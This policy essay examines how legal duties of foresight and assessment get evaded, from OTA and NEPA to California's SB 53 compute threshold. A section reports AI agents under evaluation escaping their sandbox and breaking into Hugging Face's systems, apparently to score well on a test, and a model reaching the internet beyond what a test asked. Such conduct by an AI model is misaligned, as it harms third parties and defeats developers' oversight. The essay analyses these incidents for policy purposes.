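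The charge that OTA duplicated other bodies' work looks weak in light of what happened after 1995, though this is a rough test. GAO, its successor in this work, published its first technology assessment only in November 2002, on biometrics for border control, and had completed just 16 by 2019. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that Congress turned to the National Academies more often at first, but soon went back to its earlier level of use. OTA's 750 publications include many short ones, but even if only one in ten was a full assessment, OTA produced several times as many as GAO did in a similar period. But Congress also went years without paying anyone to replace OTA's work, which suggests that few members missed the reports badly.

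The criticism that OTA's reports came too late was stronger. By the early 1990s, a typical assessment took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses (Tudor and Warner 2019, *The Congressional Futures Office*). A Congress lasts 24 months, so a committee chair who requested a study on the first day would have had about six months left to use it. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports came well after the decision. Supporters answered that OTA also testified, gave briefings and circulated working papers while a study was under way. That is a fair reply if the committee followed this work. Representative Rush Holt replied that many of the reports were still useful decades later, but this does not meet the objection, because those reports could still have arrived too late for the vote.

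Some members also thought OTA was biased. Its studies of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, angered the plan's supporters, and Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted". In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls but accused at least one of its divisions of putting the political goal of discrediting the shield first. Three outside analysts commended the disputed study after OTA's director asked them to review it, though Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. Holt thought that the technology plainly would not work as claimed and that OTA had reported as much. Whether or not OTA was biased, it depended each year on money from people its findings could embarrass.

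The Office of Technology Assessment had loyal supporters in Congress, but only a few. Tudor and Warner report that about a quarter of its studies went to committees whose chairs sat on its own board. According to the office's own closing account, board members spoke up for it "without exception" in 1995. John Gibbons, who had directed the office for 14 years, gave a different explanation that year, quoted in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one". The two explanations are compatible, because the office formally served all of Congress but only a small group of members knew its work well.

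In a policy brief published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Tudor and Warner argue against simply reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. They think Congress has plenty of expert information but too little capacity to absorb it. Between 1985 and 2015, congressional committee staff shrank by 35%, and science committee staff by 42%. House hearings fell from about 6,000 a year in the 1970s to 2,000 in 2014. In the Congress of 2013 and 2014, about 40% of the most important legislation bypassed committees entirely. So Tudor and Warner propose a Congressional Futures Office that would work closely with members and staff throughout Congress and do quick jobs, such as a technical analysis of a draft bill.

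That would deal with lateness and the narrow clientele. It would do less for long-term foresight, because an office that depends on answering immediate questions may never get to those nobody has asked. It also would not oblige a committee to consider anything. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget law left the money out. Congress has instead put more into GAO, which opened a larger science and technology office that year and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

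### South Korea, Finland, Wales and Israel

In *Technology Assessment 2.0*, Lin (2011) counts technology assessment among the tools the United States has never fully used. Other countries have tied it, or something like it, to a firmer duty.

| | What must exist | When | Who takes it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House rule | Nothing specific | No date | Nobody named |
| South Korea | An assessment of a chosen new technology | Every year | The ministries concerned |
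| Finland | A government report on the future | Once per parliamentary term | Parliament's Committee for the Future |
| Wales | Objectives and progress reports from public bodies | Progress reports every year | An auditor and a commissioner |
| Israel, 2001–2006 | Opinions on bills, at the commissioner's discretion | While a bill was pending | Committees of the Knesset |

South Korea's Framework Act on Science and Technology, passed in 2001, requires the government to assess in advance how new technologies will affect the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment, and to reflect the results in its policies. A decree under the Act requires an assessment every year, which the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning, a government research institute, carries out. The assessments began in 2003, though they did not appear every year at first, and in 2015 they covered artificial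 intelligence and gene editing.

Unlike the House rule, this duty requires an assessment by a set date, and the ministries concerned are supposed to act on the findings. Its weakness is that the government chooses which one or two technologies to assess each year, so it can postpone an awkward one without breaking the law. The government also funds the development of many of these technologies. The assessments are published, but evidence that one led a ministry to change a research program would have to come from the ministry's own plans.

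At parliament's request, Finland's government delivered its first report on the future in 1993, and parliament set up a temporary committee to answer it. The Committee for the Future became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all sitting legislators, choose technologies to study and draft parliament's reply to each government report. OTA's reports, by contrast, went to committees that could set them aside. The Finnish committee is removed from everyday politics because it does not normally handle bills or the budget. This gives its members time to debate the next 20 years, but the committees that write the laws can ignore them.

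The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 covers the Welsh government and dozens of other public bodies, including local councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that serve seven national goals, take all reasonable steps to meet them and report on progress every year. Welsh ministers must also publish a report on future trends within 12 months of each election. A Future Generations Commissioner can review a body's conduct and make recommendations. The body must publish its response and explain why if it rejects a recommendation.

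Wales also requires its Auditor General to examine, at least once in each five-year cycle, how every covered body applies the Act's central principle, which includes thinking about the long term. In *So, what's different?* (2020), the Auditor General found that public bodies supported the Act and could point to changes in how they worked, but applied the principle unevenly. A second review, *No time to lose* (2025), concluded that the Act had made some difference but had not driven the system-wide change it was meant to. These findings are disappointing, but they are better evidence than anything available on the House rule because they come from mandatory reviews.

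Residents have had little success using the Act in court. In 2019 opponents of a school closure in Neath Port Talbot relied on it, but the judge refused permission for the case to proceed and described the duty as deliberately vague, general and aspirational. For a council that sets itself weak objectives, an auditor's criticism is therefore a greater risk than a lawsuit.

Israel gave future generations a stronger voice in legislation. A 2001 law created a commissioner inside the Knesset, its parliament, who could demand information from government bodies and give opinions on bills in fields such as health, education and the environment. Committees had to give the commissioner reasonable time to prepare an opinion, so the first holder, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could delay a bill by asking to study it. Legislators came to resent this, and some objected to the cost. When Shoham's term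 ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and in 2010 it abolished the post.

OTA and the Israeli commission ended in much the same way, although only the Israeli commissioner could delay a bill. It is therefore risky to infer from the Israeli case alone that the power to delay bills leads a legislature to close a foresight body. In both cases, the legislature that received the advice could also close the body that gave it. This suggests that a foresight body needs support outside the legislature, or some protection from it, if its work is going to be inconvenient to legislators.

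### A report with a deadline

The US Global Change Research Act of 1990 is much more specific than any of the provisions above. It requires a committee of federal agencies to send the President and Congress an assessment at least every four years. The assessment must analyze the effects of global change on agriculture, energy, water, health and other listed subjects, discuss the scientific uncertainties, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

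The government published the first assessment in 2000, about six years late. The second was due in November 2004, but the administration of George W. Bush planned 21 narrower reports instead. In 2006 the Center for Biological Diversity and two other environmental groups sued. The government argued that it had discretion over the timing. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*, in August 2007, a federal court in California held that Congress had given it no such discretion, and ordered it to produce the assessment by 31 May 2008. The government published one on 29 May.

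The work was nearly three years late when the court ordered it, and it was finished nine months later. The court's task was simpler than judging the contents of an environmental impact statement, because it only had to check whether a statutory deadline had passed. The plaintiffs did not need to show that anyone had reasoned badly about the climate. Nobody could bring a similar case about the House's foresight rule, because it sets no deadline. SB 53 does name the documents it requires and sets deadlines for most of them, but only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty for a missing one.

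A deadline that outsiders can enforce still depends on their willingness to sue. The four-year schedule called for eight assessments by the end of 2023, but the government had published five in its numbered series, plus the one that the court ordered. The fifth came out in November 2023, five years after the fourth was complete, and outsiders apparently did not think a one-year delay was worth a lawsuit.

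Work on the sixth assessment broke down in April 2025. NASA canceled the contract with ICF, the consulting firm that supplied much of the research program's staff, and later that month the administration dismissed the roughly 400 volunteer authors. Its email to them said it was reevaluating the assessment's scope "in accordance with the Global Change Research Act". The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society responded by inviting papers for their own collection, which could preserve some of the research but could not fulfill the government's duty.

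The website that held the earlier assessments went offline at the end of June 2025. NASA at first indicated it would host them, but in July it said it had no legal obligation to do so because the program had met the statute's requirements by presenting the reports to Congress. The Act requires the government to submit each assessment but does not require it to keep old ones on a public website. In August, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the administration was reviewing the past reports and would publish updated versions.

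The next report is not due until November 2027, four years after the fifth assessment, so a plaintiff cannot yet repeat the argument that won in 2007. A short or slanted assessment delivered by that date would be harder to challenge than a missing one. The plaintiff would have to show that it failed to analyze the listed subjects or discuss the uncertainties, and a court would have to decide how much analysis the law requires.

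## Projects, rules and AI models that escape the duty

The Global Change Research Act requires one specific report, so nobody has to decide whether a case falls under it. Most forward-looking duties apply to a class of projects, rules or products, and someone has to decide whether each new case belongs to that class. Usually the duty-holder decides, at least at first. It also has the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply, because it then doesn't have to do a study or put bad news on record.

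Some triggers depend on a judgment, such as whether effects are "significant" or a matter is "urgent", and a duty-holder can argue its way around them. Others use a number, such as $100 million a year, which is harder to dispute, but a duty-holder can plan around it, and it goes out of date.

### Three levels of study under NEPA

An agency with a new project first checks its list of categorical exclusions, which are kinds of action it has already decided normally have no significant effect on the environment. The Bureau of Land Management's list includes snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds. If the project is on the list, officials must still look for "extraordinary circumstances" that would make an ordinary project harmful. If they find none, the agency can approve the project without further study.

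If no exclusion applies and the agency is unsure how serious the effects will be, it writes an environmental assessment, which Congress has limited to 75 pages since 2023. The assessment leads either to a full environmental impact statement (EIS) or to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the study.

The usual figures for how often each level applies come from GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014).

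| Level | Share of NEPA analyses | Outside scrutiny before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | About 95% | None required, and sometimes no written record |
| Environmental assessment | Less than 5% | The agency may invite comments |
| Full EIS | Less than 1% | The agency must invite and answer comments, and the EPA reviews the draft |

The percentages are rough estimates by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. It relied on what agencies told it because most agencies count only their EISs. The Department of Energy counted its other analyses too. Of its 9,060 analyses from 2008 to 2012, 95% were exclusions, 2.6% were environmental assessments, and 2.4% were EISs or studies of whether an old EIS needed a supplement.

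Agencies can also change a project until it no longer needs an EIS. If a planned road would drain a wetland, for example, the agency can write an environmental assessment, promise to build culverts and restore a second wetland nearby, and conclude that the remaining effects are not significant. Mandelker, in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, a 2010 review of the law's record, calls this the "strategy of choice" for compliance and repeats a claim that agencies use it 90% of the time. Congress did not provide for it in 1970, but courts accepted it, and the Council on Environmental Quality did too in guidance it issued in 2011.

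When an agency restores a wetland to avoid writing an environmental impact statement (EIS), the threat of the EIS has improved the wetland, so it is hard to call this simple evasion. But the agency also avoids the mandatory public comment and the fuller comparison of alternatives, including whether to build the road at all. The wetland benefits only if the agency keeps its promise to restore it. In 2011 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality urged agencies to monitor their mitigation, which suggests that many had not been doing so.

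Decisions can also escape the duty because of when they are made. Mandelker describes how agencies settle many important questions in regional plans, before any single project exists. In 1976 the Supreme Court held, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, that the Interior Department did not have to prepare an EIS for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, because it had studied the region without proposing a regional plan. In 1979 a federal appeals court found that NEPA did not cover a long-range transportation plan for Atlanta, even though the plan determined which projects could receive federal money and a federal agency had approved it. Congress later exempted decisions on state and regional transportation plans. NEPA still applies to each highway when it comes up for funding, after the region has already chosen highways.

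### When an exemption is sensible

A 95% exclusion rate can be reasonable. The Energy Department paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per EIS between 2003 and 2012. At that price, full statements for all 9,060 of its analyses would have cost about $12.7 billion, and most would only have confirmed that small projects have small effects. GAO notes that the few projects that do get an EIS tend to be large, complex and expensive.

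But even a low error rate matters when an agency excludes thousands of projects. If one in a thousand of the Energy Department's exclusions had covered a seriously harmful project, about nine such projects would have gone ahead unstudied in five years. In the best-known example, the government used a categorical exclusion to approve BP's exploration plan for the well beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig.

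Exemption is sensible triage when the agency defines the category before it knows which project will benefit, publishes its evidence, and records each use so that someone can check later for harm. It looks more like evasion when the official who wants the project also decides what the category covers, and no record survives. By that standard, many of NEPA's exclusions are impossible to classify. Mandelker infers from the number of court cases that agencies "push this option to the limit", but lawsuits are a biased sample because people rarely sue over minor projects such as snow fences. Inspecting a random sample of excluded projects five years later would provide much better evidence.

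### Small rules and urgent rules

A US rule requires full analysis under Executive Order 12866 mainly when its economic effect reaches $100 million a year. President Biden doubled this threshold in 2023, and President Trump restored it to $100 million in January 2025. The agency first estimates whether its own rule meets the threshold, before doing the analysis that would show what the rule costs. The White House office that reviews rules can overrule that estimate, which makes this threshold safer than one the duty-holder applies alone. The order does not adjust the threshold for inflation, so it has lost more than half its value since 1993 and covers more rules each year.

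Exceptions can greatly narrow a duty that applies only above a set cost. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires agencies to assess rules that would make state and local governments, or private firms, spend more than $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. It does not apply to independent regulatory agencies, to conditions attached to federal grants, or to rules issued without a published proposal. GAO reported in 2004 that agencies had identified only 9 of the 122 major or economically significant rules of 2001 and 2002 as containing such a mandate. Many of the others still imposed costs, but the Act's definitions excluded them.

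US law normally requires an agency to publish a draft rule and take comments, but the agency may skip this step for "good cause", when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Using this exception removes the agency's duties under the mandates act and the main requirement to study effects on small businesses. The exception does not itself remove the analysis required by the executive order, which has a separate provision for emergencies.

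A 2012 GAO report on federal rulemaking found that agencies published no proposal before issuing about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010, and cited good cause for 77% of those. Some cases were real emergencies, and in others Congress had set a deadline or dictated the content, so comments could have changed little. Agencies often asked for comments after issuing the rule instead. But for 26 of the 77 major rules in GAO's sample where they did this, they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. Even when a real emergency justifies acting before the study is done, it rarely explains why nobody did the study afterward.

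The European Commission exempts some proposals from impact assessment on similar grounds. In February 2025 it proposed an "omnibus" that would cut back EU laws on companies' sustainability reporting and their duty to check suppliers for abuses. It would release about 80% of companies from the reporting duty. The Commission cited urgency for not doing an impact assessment. Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates how EU institutions behave.

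In November 2025 Anjinho found maladministration in the preparation of the omnibus and of two earlier urgent proposals, one on farm subsidies and one on migrant smuggling. The Commission had not adequately justified the urgency or documented its reasons for departing from its own rules. Commission departments had about a day, over a weekend, to comment on the draft omnibus, and the Commission kept no record of checking the proposal against the EU's climate goals. Anjinho recommended that the Commission apply its procedures predictably and explain exceptions, but an ombudsman cannot annul a proposal.

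Companies were already spending money on reports that the Commission wanted to abolish, which gave it a reason to decide quickly whether to delay the reporting deadlines. But it proposed that delay separately, so the urgency does not explain why the permanent change to the law also had to go forward without an assessment.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early example of a legal duty triggered by the use of software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, the level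 below which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination.

Lucas Wright and colleagues measured compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study cannot show how many of the 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this, roughly, if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other evidence. An employer can therefore buy software that ranks every applicant, tell recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor among several, and decide that it doesn't need an audit. When the students found nothing,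 the employer might have used no software, used software it considered exempt, or broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The same discretion may have skewed which audits were published. Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because most hiring tools are fair, at least by this measure. But an employer that expected a lower ratio could have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or stopped using the tool, and the students would have found no report. Wright and colleagues raise this possibility, and a study of published audits alone cannot rule it out.

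In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, probably because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

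The word "possible" matters because the auditors could not always tell whether a company's tool was covered either. Requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, and why it considers the software exempt, would have given them that information at little cost to employers.

### AI models below the computing threshold

SB 53 avoids the vagueness of "substantially assist" by counting computation. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). Performing that many would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about four months at 40% of their top speed.

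On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below this line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. Better algorithms have let Anthropic train stronger models with less computing.

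The figure apparently includes everything the law counts. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot escape the law by dividing the training into stages. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Anthropic researcher has clarified that Kaplan's number also includes reinforcement learning.

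A company whose model falls below the line can still have duties under the Act, because a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, even one frontier model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceed 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic must still write a safety framework and follow it. But nearly all of the Act's duties concern the developer's frontier models, so few apply to its smaller ones.

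| For a large frontier developer | Model above 10^26 operations | Model below |
|---|---|---|
| The safety framework must cover it | Yes | No |
| Transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report | "Encouraged, but not required" to report |
| Ban on false statements about its catastrophic risk | Applies | Apparently does not apply |

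The last row follows from the Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model. A company could narrow this gap by writing a framework that covers all its models, since it must comply with its framework and may not lie about doing so. But a court might still limit those duties to the models that the Act requires a framework to cover.

Suppose a developer released a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a terrorist used it to help make a weapon that killed 60 people. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the attack to California. If the developer had used 20% more computation to train the model, it would have had to report the attack within 15 days.

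The counting rule is unclear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability, but the Act does not specify whether the computation used to train the large model, or to generate its outputs, counts toward the small one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. SB 53 also does not count the computation a model uses after training, when it works longer on a problem.

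Anthropic publishes system cards with its major Claude models whether or not they cross SB 53's threshold, and OpenAI and Google publish similar documents, so the public has probably lost little information so far. But reports on models below the threshold are voluntary, and a company can leave out unflattering sections or stop publishing the reports without breaking the law.

There is no sign that Anthropic sized its training runs to avoid the law, and cheaper training is valuable in its own right. The law's computing threshold has become outdated, because a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models as algorithms improve. Inflation has the opposite effect on the $100 million threshold for US rules, which covers more cases over time.

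Outsiders also cannot check who is covered. If a lab released a powerful model without a transparency report, they could not tell whether it had broken the law or had trained the model below the law's threshold. Wright and colleagues had the same difficulty with employers. Before Kaplan's disclosure, anyone relying on public estimates would have assumed that the law covered models that it did not cover.

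### What else could trigger the duty

California's legislators expected the definition to need revision. They wrote in the Act that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether anyone else can verify it. The department cannot change the definitions itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill.

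A broad definition burdens harmless models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out, and a narrow one misses dangerous models. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, so a Claude model just under California's threshold would be well above the EU's. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or reach, and a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. These provisions make the EU rule less likely to become outdated, but they also lead to more disputes.

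Another option is to measure the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs pace their work by pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, this score improves when a developer finds a better algorithm. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that the score doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Pachocki intended the measure for voluntary limits, and it would also come late as a legal trigger, since a developer learns the exact score only after paying for the training.

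A law could instead cover every general-purpose model from a company above a certain size. SB 53 already uses size for its heavier duties, but measures it by revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore train a model far above 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties, which don't require a framework or summaries of internal risk. Spending on computing would better measure what such a company can build. Singer and colleagues count the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

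### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find material that would help them score well on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released.

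California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Neither reason matches the statute exactly. SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident":

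- **Stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury.** Nobody reported an injury, and the agents broke into another company's systems rather than taking OpenAI's weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes.** The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human direction and evade their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing public suggests damage on that scale.
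- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.
- **Deception of the developer.** This category requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED omits the last category, which is the only one that might apply. It also describes the exclusion too broadly. The Act excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and it had not asked the agents to leave that environment.

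KQED's conclusion may well be right, but the law's text does not settle whether OpenAI had to report. That depends partly on whether the agents' conduct was deceptive, and breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deceptive. The case for a duty to report would be much stronger if the agents disguised their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The state would also have to show that the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the episode demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

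An incident at Anthropic in April fits the exclusion better. A researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found a way to the wider internet, which it had not been asked to do. The researcher had wanted to test the escape, but the extra step is harder to classify because the Act does not specify what happens when a model goes beyond the behavior a test was meant to elicit.

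OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, because SB 53 requires the state's reporting channel to be open to the public. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from anyone else.

The EU Code of Practice has a lower threshold for reporting. It counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as serious incidents, and signatories must report these breaches within five days even if no one is hurt. This seems the better design for a law meant to give early warning. Once a model has injured someone, the public may not need a regulator to point out the danger, whereas everyone can learn about it earlier from an escape that does little damage. A broader definition would bring in more trivial reports, but only a handful of companies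 would send them.

KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such escapes. Other companies may have had none, or may not have disclosed them, as the law in many cases allows. California, which has since sued OpenAI over the break-in, is considering a wider duty to report incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes dozens of recent escapes from testing environments. After those escapes, a state report in November recommended expanding incident reporting.

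### Models that stay inside the company

Unreleased models, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, also escape SB 53's requirement for a transparency report. The requirement applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. A company can use a model for months to write code, run experiments and help train its successor without having to tell the public that it exists.

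The safety framework and the confidential summaries sent to the state do cover this period. But the developer only has to summarize "any assessment" it has made, and the Act does not set how often it must make one. The summaries are also required only for models above the computing threshold, so a developer could keep a strong model trained with less computing power entirely in-house without any reporting duty under SB 53.

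The EU Code requires a model report to describe how the developer has used the model, including to build and test other models. The report isn't due until the model reaches the market, so the regulator may learn about risky internal use only after it has happened.

Neither set of rules specifies what a developer must disclose about this use, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe. They propose questions that a boilerplate answer would not satisfy. For example:

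- What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to these models?
- Do they typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether the models can consistently fool its monitoring?

Several of these require a number, which readers could compare with the previous quarter's or another company's. For example, if human review of changes fell from 90% to 30% over a year, a regulator would have reason to ask what had replaced it. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to report key test results at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, so that a model could not improve greatly without outsiders noticing.

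Developers have some good reasons to resist disclosure. Rivals could learn where a company is putting its computing power, and attackers could learn which safeguards are weak. Revealing a big shift toward automated research might also prompt competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that a company would still fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads. SB 53 already provides the confidential channel this requires, and California could make that channel far more useful by telling developers which questions to answer.

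## What environmental and regulatory assessments say, and how accurate they are

Researchers have occasionally gone back years later to compare the forecasts that agencies and companies made in environmental impact statements (EISs) and regulatory impact analyses (RIAs) with what happened. They found few outright errors, partly because so many of the forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong.

### How to audit a forecast

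An auditor first copies out every claim about the future in a finished statement and asks whether any outcome could have contradicted it. If so, the auditor looks for records of what happened, such as water samples, traffic counts or school rolls, and compares them with the forecast.

Paul Culhane's audit of US environmental impact statements, published in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), includes a good example of a vague forecast. In a 1977 statement for Shepard Park, a group of apartment buildings planned in St. Paul, Minnesota, the US housing department wrote that the school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students" from the development. Enrollment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300 in the previous seven years. The forecast would have been correct whether enrollment then fell further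 or doubled.

The Army Corps of Engineers made a riskier forecast in a 1974 EIS for a harbor channel near Boston, where it planned to blast rock close to petroleum tanks. It stated that no blast would shake the nearest building on shore faster than 0.5 inches per second. A consultant measured every blast over 36 days. Only three readings exceeded 0.23 inches per second, but one of them was 0.53. Culhane rounded that down to 0.5 and rated the forecast accurate, though a stricter auditor could have rated it inaccurate. Culhane's rating seems fair, since a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house registered 0.52.

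The Corps was nearly wrong about the blasts, even though they harmed nobody, while the housing department's statement about school capacity could hardly have been wrong. An author who expects an audit and wants a good score therefore has reason to write the way the housing department did.

That department was less careful in another 1977 EIS, for a subdivision in Virginia just north of a firing range used by prison guards and police. The statement said there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police hit several houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets. If the statement had called stray bullets "unlikely", the auditors would have had trouble faulting it.

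### Twenty-nine American statements

Culhane, H. Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher carried out the audit with funding from the US National Science Foundation. They drew a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 of them whose projects had gone ahead. The projects included dams, highways, power plants, housing and plans for public land.

The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a number, and almost two-thirds were purely verbal. Only one forecast gave a numerical probability. The statements called effects insignificant seven times as often as they called them moderately or highly significant.

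The team then tried to find out what had happened in 239 cases.

| Result | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the outcome, or complicated but basically accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Not contradicted, because the forecast was vague | 64 | 27% |
| Not contradicted for another reason, such as an effect that was obvious or not yet due | 21 | 9% |
| Somewhat off or unclear, such as an effect larger or smaller than forecast | 65 | 27% |
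| Plainly wrong, or a harm that the statement missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

A defender of EISs could add the first three rows and report that 64% of the forecasts held up, while a critic could report that only 29% were accurate. The difference depends mostly on whether a vague forecast counts as a success if it wasn't shown to be wrong. Culhane used the careful phrase "not inaccurate".

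Some forecasts were hard to judge even when the facts were clear. The Corps had justified the Boston channel by forecasting that it would "allow deeper draft tankers" to use the harbor. After the work, the number of deep-draft ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because the power station that received most of them had closed. The channel did allow deeper tankers, so the forecast was literally true, but the auditors rated it inconsistent because the project's economic case depended on the tankers coming.

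Promises to limit damage were the forecasts that did best. The 35 promises averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.80 for all forecasts. This is unsurprising, because an agency can make such a forecast come true, for example by monitoring its blasting as promised. Forecasts about controversial effects did worst, at 2.29. If forecasts are least reliable on the subjects people are arguing about, an average across all subjects makes them look more useful than they are.

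Culhane did not treat vagueness as proof of failure. The sentence about the St. Paul schools was reasonable by any common-sense standard, because the schools were emptying and a few more children would not be a problem. Congress wanted agencies to think about consequences and open their plans to criticism, and an agency can do both without giving researchers tidy data in its statement. This is a good defense of a vague sentence about spare classrooms, but a weaker one when the hazard is serious and the reader needs to know how likely the harm is and how large it could be.

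### British and Australian audits

In the largest of these audits, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions about 28 UK projects. They could audit 488 (56%) and judged 383 of those accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of the auditable predictions but only 44% of all 865.

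The remaining 377 predictions could not be audited, so their accuracy is unknown. If all of them were right, 88% of the total would have been accurate. The main obstacles to auditing were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and effects that depended on time. Only some of these are the forecaster's fault. A developer's forecast about river quality can be definite and still be impossible to audit because nobody sampled the river.

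Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements covered only predictions that were quantified, testable and important. Their accuracy averaged 44%. It was 33% where the damage proved worse than predicted, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. These percentages measure how close each prediction came to the outcome, so they do not contradict the British figure, which is the share of predictions that were roughly right. They do suggest that even predictions specific enough to test have substantial errors.

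### What the audits cannot find

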